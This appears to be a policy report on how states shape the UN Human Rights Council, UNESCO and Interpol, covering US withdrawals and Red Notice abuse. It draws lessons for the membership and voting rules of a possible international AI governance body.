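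Krueger expected 19 percent of the Council's members to have the lowest rating in 2026, but the actual share is 26 percent, or 12 of 47: Angola, Burundi, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar, Thailand and Vietnam. China and Cuba must leave in January 2027 because they will have served two terms. At current ratings, the share will then fall to 21 percent.

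About 30 percent of all countries are rated Not Free, so the Council is currently slightly freer than the world as a whole. UN Watch's *The UN Human Rights Council's Betrayal of Human Rights* (2026) classes a much higher share of members, 55 percent, as "non-democratic". That matches the share of members without a Free rating, so it apparently includes Partly Free countries such as India and Mexico. The Council does worse on an index of state abuses such as torture and political killing. *UN Human Rights Council Members*, by the Swiss think tank foraus, puts members' average score below the world's, with a decline since about 2014.

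These figures show that the membership standard has had little effect, because a Council that applied it would be much freer than the UN as a whole. They do not support the claim that dictatorships have taken over the Council.

### The vote on Xinjiang

In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang region might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States and several allies asked the Council only to debate the report. On 6 October the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

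China voted against the motion, which would have failed by 18 to 17 even without its vote. Most of the 19 opponents were rated Not Free, and a Council without them would probably have held the debate. But Indonesia, Namibia, Nepal and Senegal also voted no, and Argentina, Brazil and Mexico abstained. If those three had voted yes, the motion would have passed by 20 to 19.

The next day the Council appointed an expert to monitor human rights in Russia, by 17 votes to 6, with 24 abstentions. The vote on China had also drawn 17 yes votes, but 19 states had openly sided with China, compared with only six for Russia. Many of the states that protected China depended on its loans, investment or trade, though the record does not prove that this decided their votes.

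A powerful state can influence the Council without holding a seat. In October 2021 the Council ended its investigation of war crimes in Yemen by 21 votes to 18, after lobbying by Saudi Arabia, which led a military coalition there and was not a member at the time. An episode from June 2020, when the United States was also outside the Council, supports Cuba's complaint better than anything Cuba cited in 2006. African states proposed an inquiry into police violence against Black Americans after the murder of George Floyd, but the final text asked only for a general report on racism and policing. Human rights groups blamed American pressure.

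Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025) studied voting and sponsorship in the Human Rights Council from 2006 to 2023 and found that countries whose democratic institutions were weakening sided with autocracies on particularly sensitive and intrusive issues. A country can therefore keep a Free or Partly Free rating for years while it starts voting with autocracies on these issues.

### Israel and the American exits

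The Council's treatment of Israel is the strongest evidence of bias. In 2007 members adopted a permanent agenda on which item 7 covers the human rights situation in Palestine and other occupied Arab territories. No other conflict or country has its own item, and abuses elsewhere come under a general one. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, publicly regretted that members had singled out one regional issue. Because of item 7, the Council debates Israel's conduct at every regular session, but it refused to hold a debate on Xinjiang.

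The strongest form of the objection is that a stable majority can protect its allies and write its hostility to one state into the permanent rules. If so, a country that expects to be in the minority would be unwise to give such a body real power.

Supporters of item 7 reply that the occupation has lasted since 1967 and that American vetoes prevent the Security Council from acting on it. Both points justify frequent debate but not a separate item, because the Council can discuss any occupation under the general item.

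The United States has withdrawn from the Council twice. In June 2018 its ambassador, Nikki Haley, announced the first withdrawal and complained that "human rights abusers continue to serve on, and be elected to" the Council, quoted by Frantzman (2018) in *Is the UNHRC an 'old boys club' of dictators?*. The United States returned as a member in 2022. In February 2025 Trump signed an order to withdraw again, which also covered UNESCO. The American term had already ended in December 2024, so the United States had no seat to give up, and the order meant that it would stop taking part. In November 2025 it did not attend the Council's scheduled review of the US human rights record.

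### What the Council has done anyway

Abusive members often lose votes. The Council opened investigations of Burundi in 2016 and Sudan in October 2023, and extended one of Venezuela's government in October 2022, while each country was a member. The Sudan vote was 19 to 16, with 12 abstentions. According to the Associated Press, current missions cover Ukraine, Sudan, and Israel and the Palestinian territories, and independent experts report on North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. These investigators cannot force a government to let them in, but they collect evidence that prosecutors may later use.

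These votes seem to reflect shifting majorities that protect states many others depend on (China and Saudi Arabia, and at times the United States) and leave weaker or more isolated governments exposed. If one bloc had captured the Council, the votes should have gone the other way. On Israel, however, the majority has been lasting.

It is hard to establish whether American membership changes outcomes, because the evidence consists largely of before-and-after comparisons. Before the United States first took a seat in June 2009, five of the Council's 11 special sessions, which it can call on urgent crises, concerned Israel's conduct. Between then and the American exit in June 2018, three of 17 concerned Israel's conduct, and the United States was a member for all but one year of that period. American diplomats can claim some credit for the decline, but wars also broke out in Libya and Syria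 in those years, and Syria alone accounted for five of the 17 sessions.

The first American absence is a partial test of how much American membership matters. Between mid-2018 and the end of 2021, the Council created investigations of Venezuela, Libya and Ethiopia without an American vote. Because the American seat belongs to the Western group, it went to Iceland rather than to an opponent, and in 2019 Iceland led a successful resolution on killings in the Philippines' war on drugs. The United States returned in 2022 and lost the Xinjiang vote, and item 7 stayed on the agenda through every American term. American membership seems to affect which crises get attention more than it affects the results of votes, although effective lobbying by one large state could sometimes decide votes with margins of two or three.

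The loss of American money may do more damage. According to CIVICUS Lens' *System under strain*, the UN expected to cut its human rights resources by 15 percent in 2026 and the jobs they fund by 18 percent. The Council has already shortened its sessions.

### Membership rules for an AI body

An AI body could copy the Council's wording and require members to uphold "the highest standards" of AI safety. This would probably fail for the same reason, since each voter would interpret the requirement privately. A factual test would work better. For example, a state could be eligible only if its labs had admitted the body's evaluators and reported serious incidents over the previous two years, with the secretariat publishing the result. Bolton's proposed ban on sanctioned states was also factual, but it would have excluded only weaker governments, because the Security Council's permanent members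 can veto sanctions against themselves. A test based on inspections would instead apply mainly to the United States and China, and both could object that only they had to qualify for their seats.

Vote trading could be worse for an AI board than at the Council. A government without an AI industry may care far more about a port loan or access to advanced chips than about who sits on the board, so its vote would be easy to buy. Closed slates make such bargains safer for the candidate buying votes, because no rival can offer better terms.

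Members would also judge cases involving their own companies. One remedy is to bar a state from voting on its own labs, but the Xinjiang result shows that this may achieve little when the state has enough allies. Another is to let a minority start an inquiry. Under resolution 60/251, a third of the Council's members, 16 states, can call a special session. The 17 states that wanted a debate on Xinjiang could have called one but did not, perhaps because they expected to lose the vote on any resolution. Israel's opponents used the same rule repeatedly in the Council's first three years. If one-third of an AI body's members could demand an inspection, a majority would find it harder to shield a reckless lab, but a hostile minority could also send inspectors to the same American or Chinese lab again and again.

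## UNESCO and the United States withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The February 2025 order that ended American participation in the Human Rights Council also put the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) under review. The Paris-based agency has 194 members and is best known for its World Heritage list, but it also wrote the first AI principles that almost every government adopted. The United States will leave for the third time on 31 December 2026, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*.

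### Three exits and two returns

The first quarrel, in the 1970s, was about news. A few Western agencies supplied most of the foreign news in poor countries' papers, and developing countries objected that Africans and Asians were reading about their own neighbours in reports written for readers in London, Paris or New York. They used their majority in UNESCO to call for a "new world information and communication order". Their complaint about the agencies' market power was fair, but the Soviet Union also backed the campaign, and some of the ideas being discussed, such as official licences for journalists, would have helped governments control their own press.

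American officials also thought that UNESCO's Senegalese director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, ran the organization badly. When the State Department gave notice in December 1983, it said that UNESCO had "extraneously politicized" virtually every subject it dealt with. It also cited a growing budget and hostility to free markets and a free press. The United States left at the end of 1984, and UNESCO lost a quarter of its budget.

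This exit may have helped change UNESCO. M'Bow stepped down in 1987, his successors cut posts, and UNESCO dropped the news campaign. President George W. Bush said the organization had reformed, and the United States rejoined in 2003. But the return took 19 years, and because the Cold War had also ended by then, it is hard to say how much the American absence contributed to these changes.

The second break began on 31 October 2011, when UNESCO's members voted 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions, to admit Palestine. Schaefer (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* that American laws from the 1990s still forbid payments to UN organizations that grant the Palestinians full membership. The Obama administration therefore had to stop paying dues that made up about 22 percent of UNESCO's budget. The unpaid dues mounted, and in 2013 the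 United States lost its vote, according to NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO*.

The same laws would probably apply to an AI agency inside the UN system. If its members admitted Palestine, the United States would have to stop funding it and could eventually lose its vote, even if it had no complaint about the agency's work on AI. Congress would have to pass an exception to prevent this.

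In October 2017 the first Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO a second time, at the end of 2018. It cited mounting arrears, the need for reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias". The arrears were a weak reason because they resulted from American law. The charge of bias was stronger, because in 2016 UNESCO's board had adopted a resolution on Jerusalem that used only the Muslim name for a site holy to both Muslims and Jews.

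On 30 June 2023 UNESCO's members approved the United States' return by 132 votes to 10, with China and Russia among the opponents. The Biden administration rejoined in July and agreed to pay off about $619 million in arrears. Two years later the second Trump administration announced the third US exit. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, State Department spokesperson Bruce (2025) accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes". She also objected to its focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which are 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and climate, and said that admitting Palestine had fed anti-Israel rhetoric. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) point out in *Here We Go Again* that both American parties oppose Palestine's admission.

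UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported that Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said she deeply regretted the decision. She argued that the American reasons were the same as seven years earlier, although tensions had eased. Since 2018, UNESCO's members had in fact usually settled their texts on Jerusalem by consensus. Azoulay also pointed to UNESCO's work on Holocaust education, and said American money now made up only 8 percent of the agency's total budget, so this exit should do less financial damage than the earlier ones.

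### The AI recommendation

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. Under the Recommendation, which is not binding, governments should assess the effects of AI systems on people's rights, protect personal data and keep humans responsible for decisions. UNESCO helps governments apply it by reviewing their laws, institutions and skills, and dozens of countries have taken part.

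Biden's officials cited Chinese influence over such work as a reason to return. In March 2023 John Bass, then an under secretary of state, said that a country serious about "digital-age competition with China" could not stay away from a body that shapes how the world teaches science and technology. Congress had already made an exception to its funding ban for UNESCO, partly to help counter China.

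The Recommendation is weak evidence that China gained from the American absence. It advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which Western governments often accuse China of doing. If China had controlled the drafting, it would probably not have included that sentence. European states and Japan were still members and could argue for positions close to the American one. But China also had little to lose by accepting the sentence, since nobody can enforce it.

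The United States had lost its vote in UNESCO four years before it announced its exit in 2017. Even if it had stayed, it could not have voted on the Recommendation without paying its arrears.

Evidence of Chinese influence is stronger outside the text. After the United States left, China became the largest payer of UNESCO's dues. In November 2023, members approved a UNESCO institute for science and technology education in Shanghai, which was close to what Bass had worried about. Preparations began while the United States was out, but approval came four months after it rejoined, so US membership alone did not stop the project. China seems to have gained offices and standing from the US absence, but its effect on the AI principles is much harder to find.

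The press statement of July 2025 does not mention China, but according to the New York Post, the White House had also objected to pro-Chinese bias at UNESCO when it reviewed the organization. Chinese influence was thus a reason to join for Biden's officials and a reason to leave for Trump's. The two administrations could have believed the same facts and differed only on whether the United States could change UNESCO from inside, and two years of membership was too short to settle that question.

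AFP's *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026) reports that UNESCO's new director-general, Khaled el-Enany, proposed in September 2026 that the organization become a "true moderator" of the global debate on AI risks. The United States, which has the most frontier AI labs, will not be a member from January 2027. American companies can still take part, and in 2024 Microsoft and Salesforce signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation, but companies represent only themselves and cannot vote on the next text.

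### The review of all memberships

The February 2025 order, Executive Order 14199, went well beyond UNESCO. Trump gave the Secretary of State 180 days to review every international organization and treaty the United States belonged to. According to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, he accused some UN bodies of drifting from their mission, spreading antisemitism and acting against American interests.

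The results came five months late, on 7 January 2026, when Trump ordered the government to leave 31 UN entities and 35 other bodies. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them but gives no reason for any single choice. Many are small, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Others are central to their fields, above all the UN's climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments and is a common model for proposals on AI. Trump also ended US participation in the board through which the heads of UN agencies coordinate their work, including their work on AI. A month later, the United States voted against appointing the UN AI Panel.

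For UN entities, "withdrawal" means that the US government stops participating in them and funding them as far as the law allows. Many of these entities are offices or programmes of the UN itself, which the United States cannot formally leave while it remains a UN member.

The administration gave its reasons mainly for the list as a whole. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* complained of money spent "with little return", radical climate policies and threats to sovereignty. The State Department added a longer list of faults, quoted in CFJC Today's *US will exit dozens of international organizations*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also cited particular UN agencies as examples of dysfunction, according to New Kerala's *US Declares Era of Traditional Multilateralism Over, Withdraws from 66 Bodies* (2026). The table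 sorts the general grounds and compares them with the reasons for leaving UNESCO.

| Announcement | Waste | Ideology | Sovereignty | Capture or bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 1983 | Growing budget | Hostility to free markets and a free press | None stated | Politicized work |
| UNESCO, 2017 | Arrears, need for reform | None stated | None stated | Bias against Israel |
| UNESCO, 2025 | None stated | Social causes, development goals | None stated | Anti-Israel rhetoric |
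| 66 bodies, White House, 2026 | Little return for billions of dollars | Climate policies, "globalist agendas" | Global governance | None stated |
| 66 bodies, State Department, 2026 | Redundant, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run | Diversity, gender and climate programmes | Threat to sovereignty and freedoms | "Captured" by unnamed actors |

The United States complained of bias in all three of its UNESCO exits, but in 2017 and 2025 the alleged bias was against Israel, and no announcement accused a rival power of running the organization. In January 2026 the State Department listed seven faults, of which one was capture and five were waste or poor management. Officials made bias central to their case for leaving WHO and the Human Rights Council, so those exits are not typical of the wider policy.

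The list also includes bodies that rivals of the United States could not have captured. Neither Russia nor China belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that oppose internet censorship, or to the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, which helps Western states resist sabotage and disinformation. Roughly a quarter of the 66 bodies deal with climate, energy or the environment, which fits the complaint about ideology much better.

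Rubio would probably reply that an organization with an ideology is not neutral. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, he wrote that many organizations now serve a "globalist project" and "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty". On this view, officials who treat one side of a dispute over gender or climate policy as simply expertise have taken sides, even if no government told them to.

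That can happen, and it is a real risk for an AI body whose staff might regard one approach to regulation as correct. But the development goals are a poor example. All UN members, including the United States, endorsed them in 2015, so UNESCO's staff were following members' instructions when they promoted the goals. The American government had changed its mind, and an agency that continues an agreed programme will look partisan to a member that no longer supports the programme.

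In September 2026, months after the January list, the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before. According to Lee (2026), in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, the administration generally accuses such bodies of exceeding their mandates, being inefficient or "not adapting to U.S. policies". The last charge is nearly the opposite of a demand for neutrality.

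### What the United States kept

The January list leaves out several technical agencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for international flights, and the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. According to CSIS, as of September 2025 the United States had committed money that year to the regular budgets of only these three organizations. For 2026 the administration also requested funds for the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). CGD, a Washington development policy think tank, counted 25 organizations in the 2026 budget request, down from 74 in 2024.

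The administration has not published its reasons for staying in these agencies, so any explanation is an inference. The voting rule does not explain the choice, because the ITU, ICAO and the IAEA all give each state one vote in their plenary assemblies. Nor does freedom from Chinese influence, since Chinese officials headed both the ITU and ICAO until early this decade. Technical work is not a sufficient explanation either, because the administration chose to leave the IPCC, whose work is also technical.

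A better explanation is that the United States needs these agencies' work and cannot easily replace it. American airlines and satellite operators depend on common rules, and international nuclear inspectors can enter countries that would never admit American ones. The United States also has influence to protect. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American, and Washington backed her for a second term. The Record noted that the list also spared a UN group on cybersecurity in which the United States and its allies were resisting Russian and Chinese proposals. In at least some technology bodies, then, the United States responded to a rival's influence by staying and opposing it.

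This is mildly encouraging for an AI body. The United States might accept one state, one vote voting in an agency whose safety tests let American models into foreign markets, or one that could inspect Chinese labs. It would have little reason to stay in an agency that only published principles.

But the United States does not always pay its dues to the organizations it remains in. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was short of a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of missing American dues. It may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. In October 2026, Stricker (2026) noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department itself described two agencies facing funding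 limits as directly advancing American security.

### Whether leaving costs influence

Critics argue that exits and unpaid dues cause the loss of influence that the United States complains about. Experts told Axios that leaving UNESCO would let China increase its influence across the UN (*U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes*, 2025). In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (2026), Romero and Patrick make the same case about WHO. They expect China's promised $500 million to entrench the Chinese influence that Trump fears, although that sum includes ordinary dues.

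The loss of votes is easier to demonstrate. UNESCO took away the American vote in 2013 over unpaid dues. The United States owed the UN about $4 billion in spring 2026, although it disputes part of the sum. Schaefer warned that it could lose its General Assembly vote in 2027 if it does not pay. It would keep its Security Council veto.

However, a vote is worth less to a country that usually loses. In March 2026 the United States forced a vote on a UN text about women's rights, partly because it objected to "broad language on regulation of AI", and lost by 37 to 1. In July the Assembly extended the term of the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, despite an American threat to reassess funding (Brunnstrom, 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*). This isolation is not entirely new. By Schaefer's figures, when Assembly questions came to a vote over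 more than four decades, other states voted with the United States only about 35 percent of the time, though it was the UN's largest donor for most of that period.

When a state leaves, it mainly loses its part in the work that comes before a vote, such as drafting texts, placing staff and building alliances. This loss is hard to measure, and the damage may take years to appear. The same loss would matter a great deal in an AI body, because whoever drafts a technical standard decides most of its content.

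Rubio responded that the United States is leaving an "outdated" model of cooperation, not the world, according to New Kerala and the Washington Examiner's *Rubio defends Trump withdrawal from 66 international orgs*. The administration also says its pressure gets results. In July 2026, it claimed credit for more than $1 billion in UN budget cuts over six months, including a $550 million cut to peacekeeping that all 193 members approved (Lachter, 2026, *Trump administration touts more than $1B in UN budget cuts*).

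Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, gave a generous estimate of roughly $570 million for the cut to the regular budget. Schaefer, who supports the pressure, puts it at $270 million. Even the lower figure is the largest reduction in the UN's history. The pressure also has a precedent in the Helms-Biden agreement of 1999, under which the United States paid arrears in return for lower dues and management reforms.

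The United States had its clearest success in a body it had not left. In October 2025 the IMO's members were due to adopt a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. Trump threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision. Romero and Patrick note that several Caribbean states that had earlier supported the plan abstained or voted for delay. The United States persuaded them through its markets and ports, and a country without either could not have done the same. Its frontier labs and advanced chips would give it similar leverage over an AI body, whatever the voting rule, so other members would have good reason to worry about capture by Washington.

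The administration got most of its results by withholding money rather than by leaving organizations. In April 2026 American diplomats were working from a list of nine reforms that the UN had to make before the United States would pay more of its dues. Most were about costs, such as pensions and business-class travel, but one was about neutrality. It demanded that the UN stop China from paying tens of millions of dollars a year into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. That demand is specific enough for anyone to see whether the UN has accepted it. Schaefer would like every withdrawal to come with a similarly specific explanation, so that a future president who wanted to rejoin would have to show what had changed. For most of the 66 bodies there is no such explanation, and their officials can only guess what would bring the United States back.

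## Interpol: Red Notices and disputed presidencies

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, does practical work that governments cannot easily replace, like the technical agencies that the United States has stayed in. From its headquarters in Lyon, it runs databases and a communications network through which the police of 196 member countries ask one another for help, but it makes no arrests. Some governments use this network to pursue their critics abroad, which they can do without controlling the organization.

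### Red Notices, diffusions and Article 3

A Red Notice is a request to police worldwide to find a person and provisionally arrest them, so that the country seeking them can request extradition. It is based on an arrest warrant or court order from that country but, as INTERPOL's *Red Notices* explains, is not itself an arrest warrant. Interpol cannot compel anyone to act on it, and each member decides what legal force it has. Police in some countries will arrest a person based on a notice alone, while the US Justice Department does not consider a notice sufficient grounds for arrest. Even without an arrest, banks may close the person's accounts and consulates may refuse them visas, according to Fair Trials' *INTERPOL Red Notices and Diffusions*.

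Like a Red Notice, a diffusion can ask for an arrest, but one country's police send it directly to the countries they choose. Other members cannot see a Red Notice until Interpol's reviewers have approved it. A diffusion arrives by email before the reviewers have finished, with a warning that Interpol has not yet authorised it, according to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*. If the reviewers then reject it, Interpol asks the recipients to update their databases, but some may already have acted on it.

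Article 3 of Interpol's constitution makes it "strictly forbidden" for the organization to undertake political, military, religious or racial activities. Members had good reason to want this ban. After annexing Austria in 1938, Nazi Germany took over Interpol's predecessor in Vienna, and Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Nazi security police, became its president in 1940.

Article 3 is easy to apply to a charge such as insulting the president, but much harder to apply when a government accuses an opposition politician of embezzlement, because the politician may be a dissident and also guilty. Reviewers must judge whether the political or the ordinary criminal side of the case predominates. They consider the person's status and the wider political context, using a guide that the International Bar Association's *2024 INTERPOL Repository of Practice* describes. A government that wants to pursue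 a critic therefore has reason to allege fraud or terrorism rather than a political offence.

### A Russian request and its deletion

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian company that makes magnesium and rare earths, partly for military hardware. The state wanted to nationalise the company. In June 2022 the Russian authorities accused Pestrikov, whose wife and daughter are Ukrainian, of abetting the misappropriation of funds. He fled, and Russia sent a diffusion asking selected countries to arrest him, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol had announced that its headquarters would have to approve every Russian notice and diffusion, but this extra check evidently did not stop the diffusion against Pestrikov.

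From France, Pestrikov complained to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an independent body and the only part of Interpol that can hear an individual's request for deletion. After seven months, on 17 April 2024, he learned that the diffusion had been removed. By then he had been unable to leave France for nearly two years. Interpol's officials had found that the Russian police information was "formulaic" and that the file had a "mostly political dimension".

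Deleting a Red Notice faster does not always help the person it names. Moroccan police detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 because of a Chinese Red Notice. Tatlow (2026) reported in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* that Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, yet Hasan spent 43 months in jail. Once Morocco was holding him, China could pursue his extradition without Interpol, and Morocco's highest court approved it in December 2021. Morocco freed him in 2025, and he now lives in Canada.

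### How many requests fail

Interpol issued 19,568 Red Notices in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2015 (Tatlow and Feng, 2026, *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"*). The most complete figures for refusals and complaints are for 2024. The counts below come from Red Notice Monitor, a website that tracks abuse of the system; the French investigative outlet Disclose; and two law firms' summaries, Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* and Estlund Law's *INTERPOL’s CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024*.

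| Interpol in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Red Notices issued | 15,548 |
| Notices and diffusions that the secretariat refused or cancelled | 2,462 |
| – on human rights grounds (Article 2) | 111 |
| – on grounds of political, military, religious or racial character (Article 3) | 194 |
| – for other reasons, such as missing information | 2,157 |
| Admissible requests to the Commission | 2,586 |
| People whose files the Commission deleted after a complaint | at least 322 |

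At most one in eight of the 2,462 requests failed on political or human rights grounds, although critics often quote the full figure as a measure of repression. The total was 54 percent higher than in 2023, which could mean more abuse or better checking.

The Commission's deletions are a better guide to what the secretariat missed. About 45 percent of requests to the Commission asked for deletion, according to Red Notice Law Journal, which would be roughly 1,160 requests. With 322 deletions, more than a quarter of these would have succeeded, although some decisions concerned requests from earlier years. People who find a lawyer and complain are also not a random sample. Some 86,000 Red Notices are in circulation, and many of their subjects do not know about them, since Interpol makes fewer than a tenth public.

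### The states most often accused

Interpol does not publish Red Notice figures by country. A whistleblower gave thousands of internal files to Disclose and the BBC, which reported on them in January 2026. In September 2024, Russia had the most Red Notices in circulation (4,817), followed by Peru (4,457) and Tajikistan (3,493), according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*.

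These totals are weak evidence of abuse. Relative to population, Peru has about four times as many notices as Russia, and it is not among the countries usually accused. The results of complaints are stronger evidence. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* found that nearly half of the 194 Russian files the Commission reviewed in 2024 broke Interpol's rules. That would be around 30 percent of all deletions that year, while Russia has about 6 percent of the Red Notices. In the first four months of 2024, the secretariat also blocked 14 Russian requests before they went out. Seven were for judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin.

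The evidence against other governments varies in strength:

- **Tajikistan** has about ten times as many notices per head as Russia. Disclose found that it pursues dissidents on bogus terrorism charges.
- **Turkey** ranked ninth. In a confidential memo of January 2025, Interpol's secretariat noted that a higher share of its files broke the rules than for most countries.
- **China** ranked seventh and has used notices against Uyghurs, including Hasan. It says that it follows Interpol's rules.
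- **Belarus** reported a car belonging to the opposition figure Veronika Tsepkalo as stolen, and police arrested her at the Albanian-Greek border in August 2024. Interpol later removed 83 Belarusian entries from its stolen-vehicle database.
- **Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan** appear among 11 politically motivated cases that Freedom House documented for 2025, according to Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026).

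Democracies misuse the system too, though less often. Japan obtained a Red Notice against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson in 2012, and he spent five months in prison in Greenland in 2024. Interpol deleted the notice in 2025, citing political elements in the case.

Governments also bring their disputes with one another to Interpol. In August 2026 Turkey requested a Red Notice for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Britain has reportedly asked Interpol to reject any Argentine requests to arrest people working on an oil project off the Falkland Islands (Sanguinetti, 2026, *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project*).

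### Four presidential elections

Interpol's members elect a president by secret ballot, with one vote each. The post is part-time and unpaid. The president chairs the annual assembly and the 13-member Executive Committee, which meets three times a year. The secretary-general, currently Valdecy Urquiza of Brazil, runs daily operations, as African Insider notes. Interpol needs the committee's approval to suspend a country's access to notices for a long period. The president could try to protect a home government accused of abuse from suspension, but would need the support of other committee members.

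In November 2016 Interpol's members elected Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, as president. Human rights groups feared that China would use the post to hunt dissidents. In 2017 Interpol issued a Red Notice for Guo Wengui, an exiled businessman who was accusing Chinese leaders of corruption. (An American jury convicted Guo of fraud in 2024, in a separate case.) But in February 2018 Interpol deleted a Chinese notice against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur leader living in Germany whom Beijing calls a terrorist. Meng's presidency therefore did not give China control over a case that was very important to it.

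Meng Hongwei, Interpol's elected president, flew to China in September 2018 and disappeared. On 7 October the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. China had in effect removed Interpol's president by detaining him, and Interpol accepted the resignation without any public inquiry into whether he had written it freely. In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Meng to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes. His wife maintains that the case was political.

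Alexander Prokopchuk, a Russian police general who had led Interpol's Moscow bureau while it sought the arrest of Kremlin critics, was the favourite to replace him. American senators campaigned against Prokopchuk, Ukraine threatened to suspend its membership, and the United States endorsed Kim Jong-yang of South Korea. Kim won in November 2018, reportedly by 101 votes to 61. The Kremlin complained of foreign interference in the vote. The United States did apply pressure, but governments lobby in all such elections, and the bureau's record under Prokopchuk was a fair reason to oppose him.

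In 2021 similar objections failed to stop the election of Ahmed Naser al-Raisi, inspector general of the United Arab Emirates' interior ministry, as Interpol's president. Two British men, Matthew Hedges and Ali Issa Ahmad, had filed complaints accusing him of responsibility for their torture in Emirati detention, which the Emirates denied. Al-Raisi won nearly 69 percent of the votes in the third round, and French investigators later opened an inquiry. A few years before the election, his government had pledged €50 million to Interpol projects through a foundation. Nobody has shown that the money bought votes, but a police force that benefits from such projects has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor.

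Al-Raisi's term ended in November 2025, when Lucas Philippe of France won the presidency with 84 votes, or 51.2 percent, according to Morocco World News. Two African candidates received a combined 20 votes, so the main rival, Mustafa Serkan Sabanca of Turkey, received at most 60. Red Notice Monitor's *2025 INTERPOL General Assembly closes with vital election outcome* (2025) argued that a Turkish victory would have been a disaster, given Turkey's record. At the same meeting, members elected Wang Yong of China as vice-president for Asia.

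Campaigns over Interpol's presidency have attracted more attention than the office's powers justify. Russia's candidate lost the 2018 election, but Russia was still the heaviest user of Red Notices in 2024. A member country can abuse Interpol without a majority or the presidency because its police can file requests directly. Fear of capture can therefore lead governments to guard the leadership and neglect the routine channels for requests.

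### What the reforms changed

Interpol set up a task force in 2016 to review requests before publication, and later had it recheck old ones. Its staff check whether a wanted person is a refugee or an activist and follow politics in the requesting country. The main weakness is that they rely largely on that country's documents. They do not test the evidence and cannot hear from the accused, as Red Notice Monitor's *Back to basics part 2* points out.

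The task force is also small for its job. It has 45 staff, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*. At the 2025 rate, that is about 435 new Red Notices per person each year, not counting diffusions or old files. A task force lawyer told INTERPOL in an interview that some of the staff are police officers seconded from member countries. They bring local knowledge, but this arrangement means that governments filing requests also supply some of the reviewers.

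In March 2017, a new statute made the Commission's decisions binding on the secretariat. The Commission's annual budget rose from €2.5 million in 2024 to €4 million in 2025, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. It is supposed to decide requests for access to data within four months and requests for deletion within nine. The ECBA (2026), an association of European criminal defence lawyers, found that it misses these deadlines very often. Yuriy Nemets, a lawyer who specialises in removing notices, told Disclose that Interpol had improved its complaints system but stopped while it was still badly outdated.

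Members changed the Commission's statute and the data rules again in November 2025. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules*, call the changes to the data rules minor. In July 2026 Interpol invited civil society groups to contribute to a further review of the statute.

Interpol can also restrict a country that repeatedly breaks the rules, by checking its requests more closely or suspending its access. Six countries were under such measures in April 2025, including Russia, Belarus and Syria. Turkey was not, although the secretariat had written a memo about its record, and Russian officials could fairly ask why. Interpol then eased the restrictions on Russia in 2025 without announcing it, although its staff had recorded "flagrant violations" that January. Even specialist lawyers are unsure which restrictions still apply.

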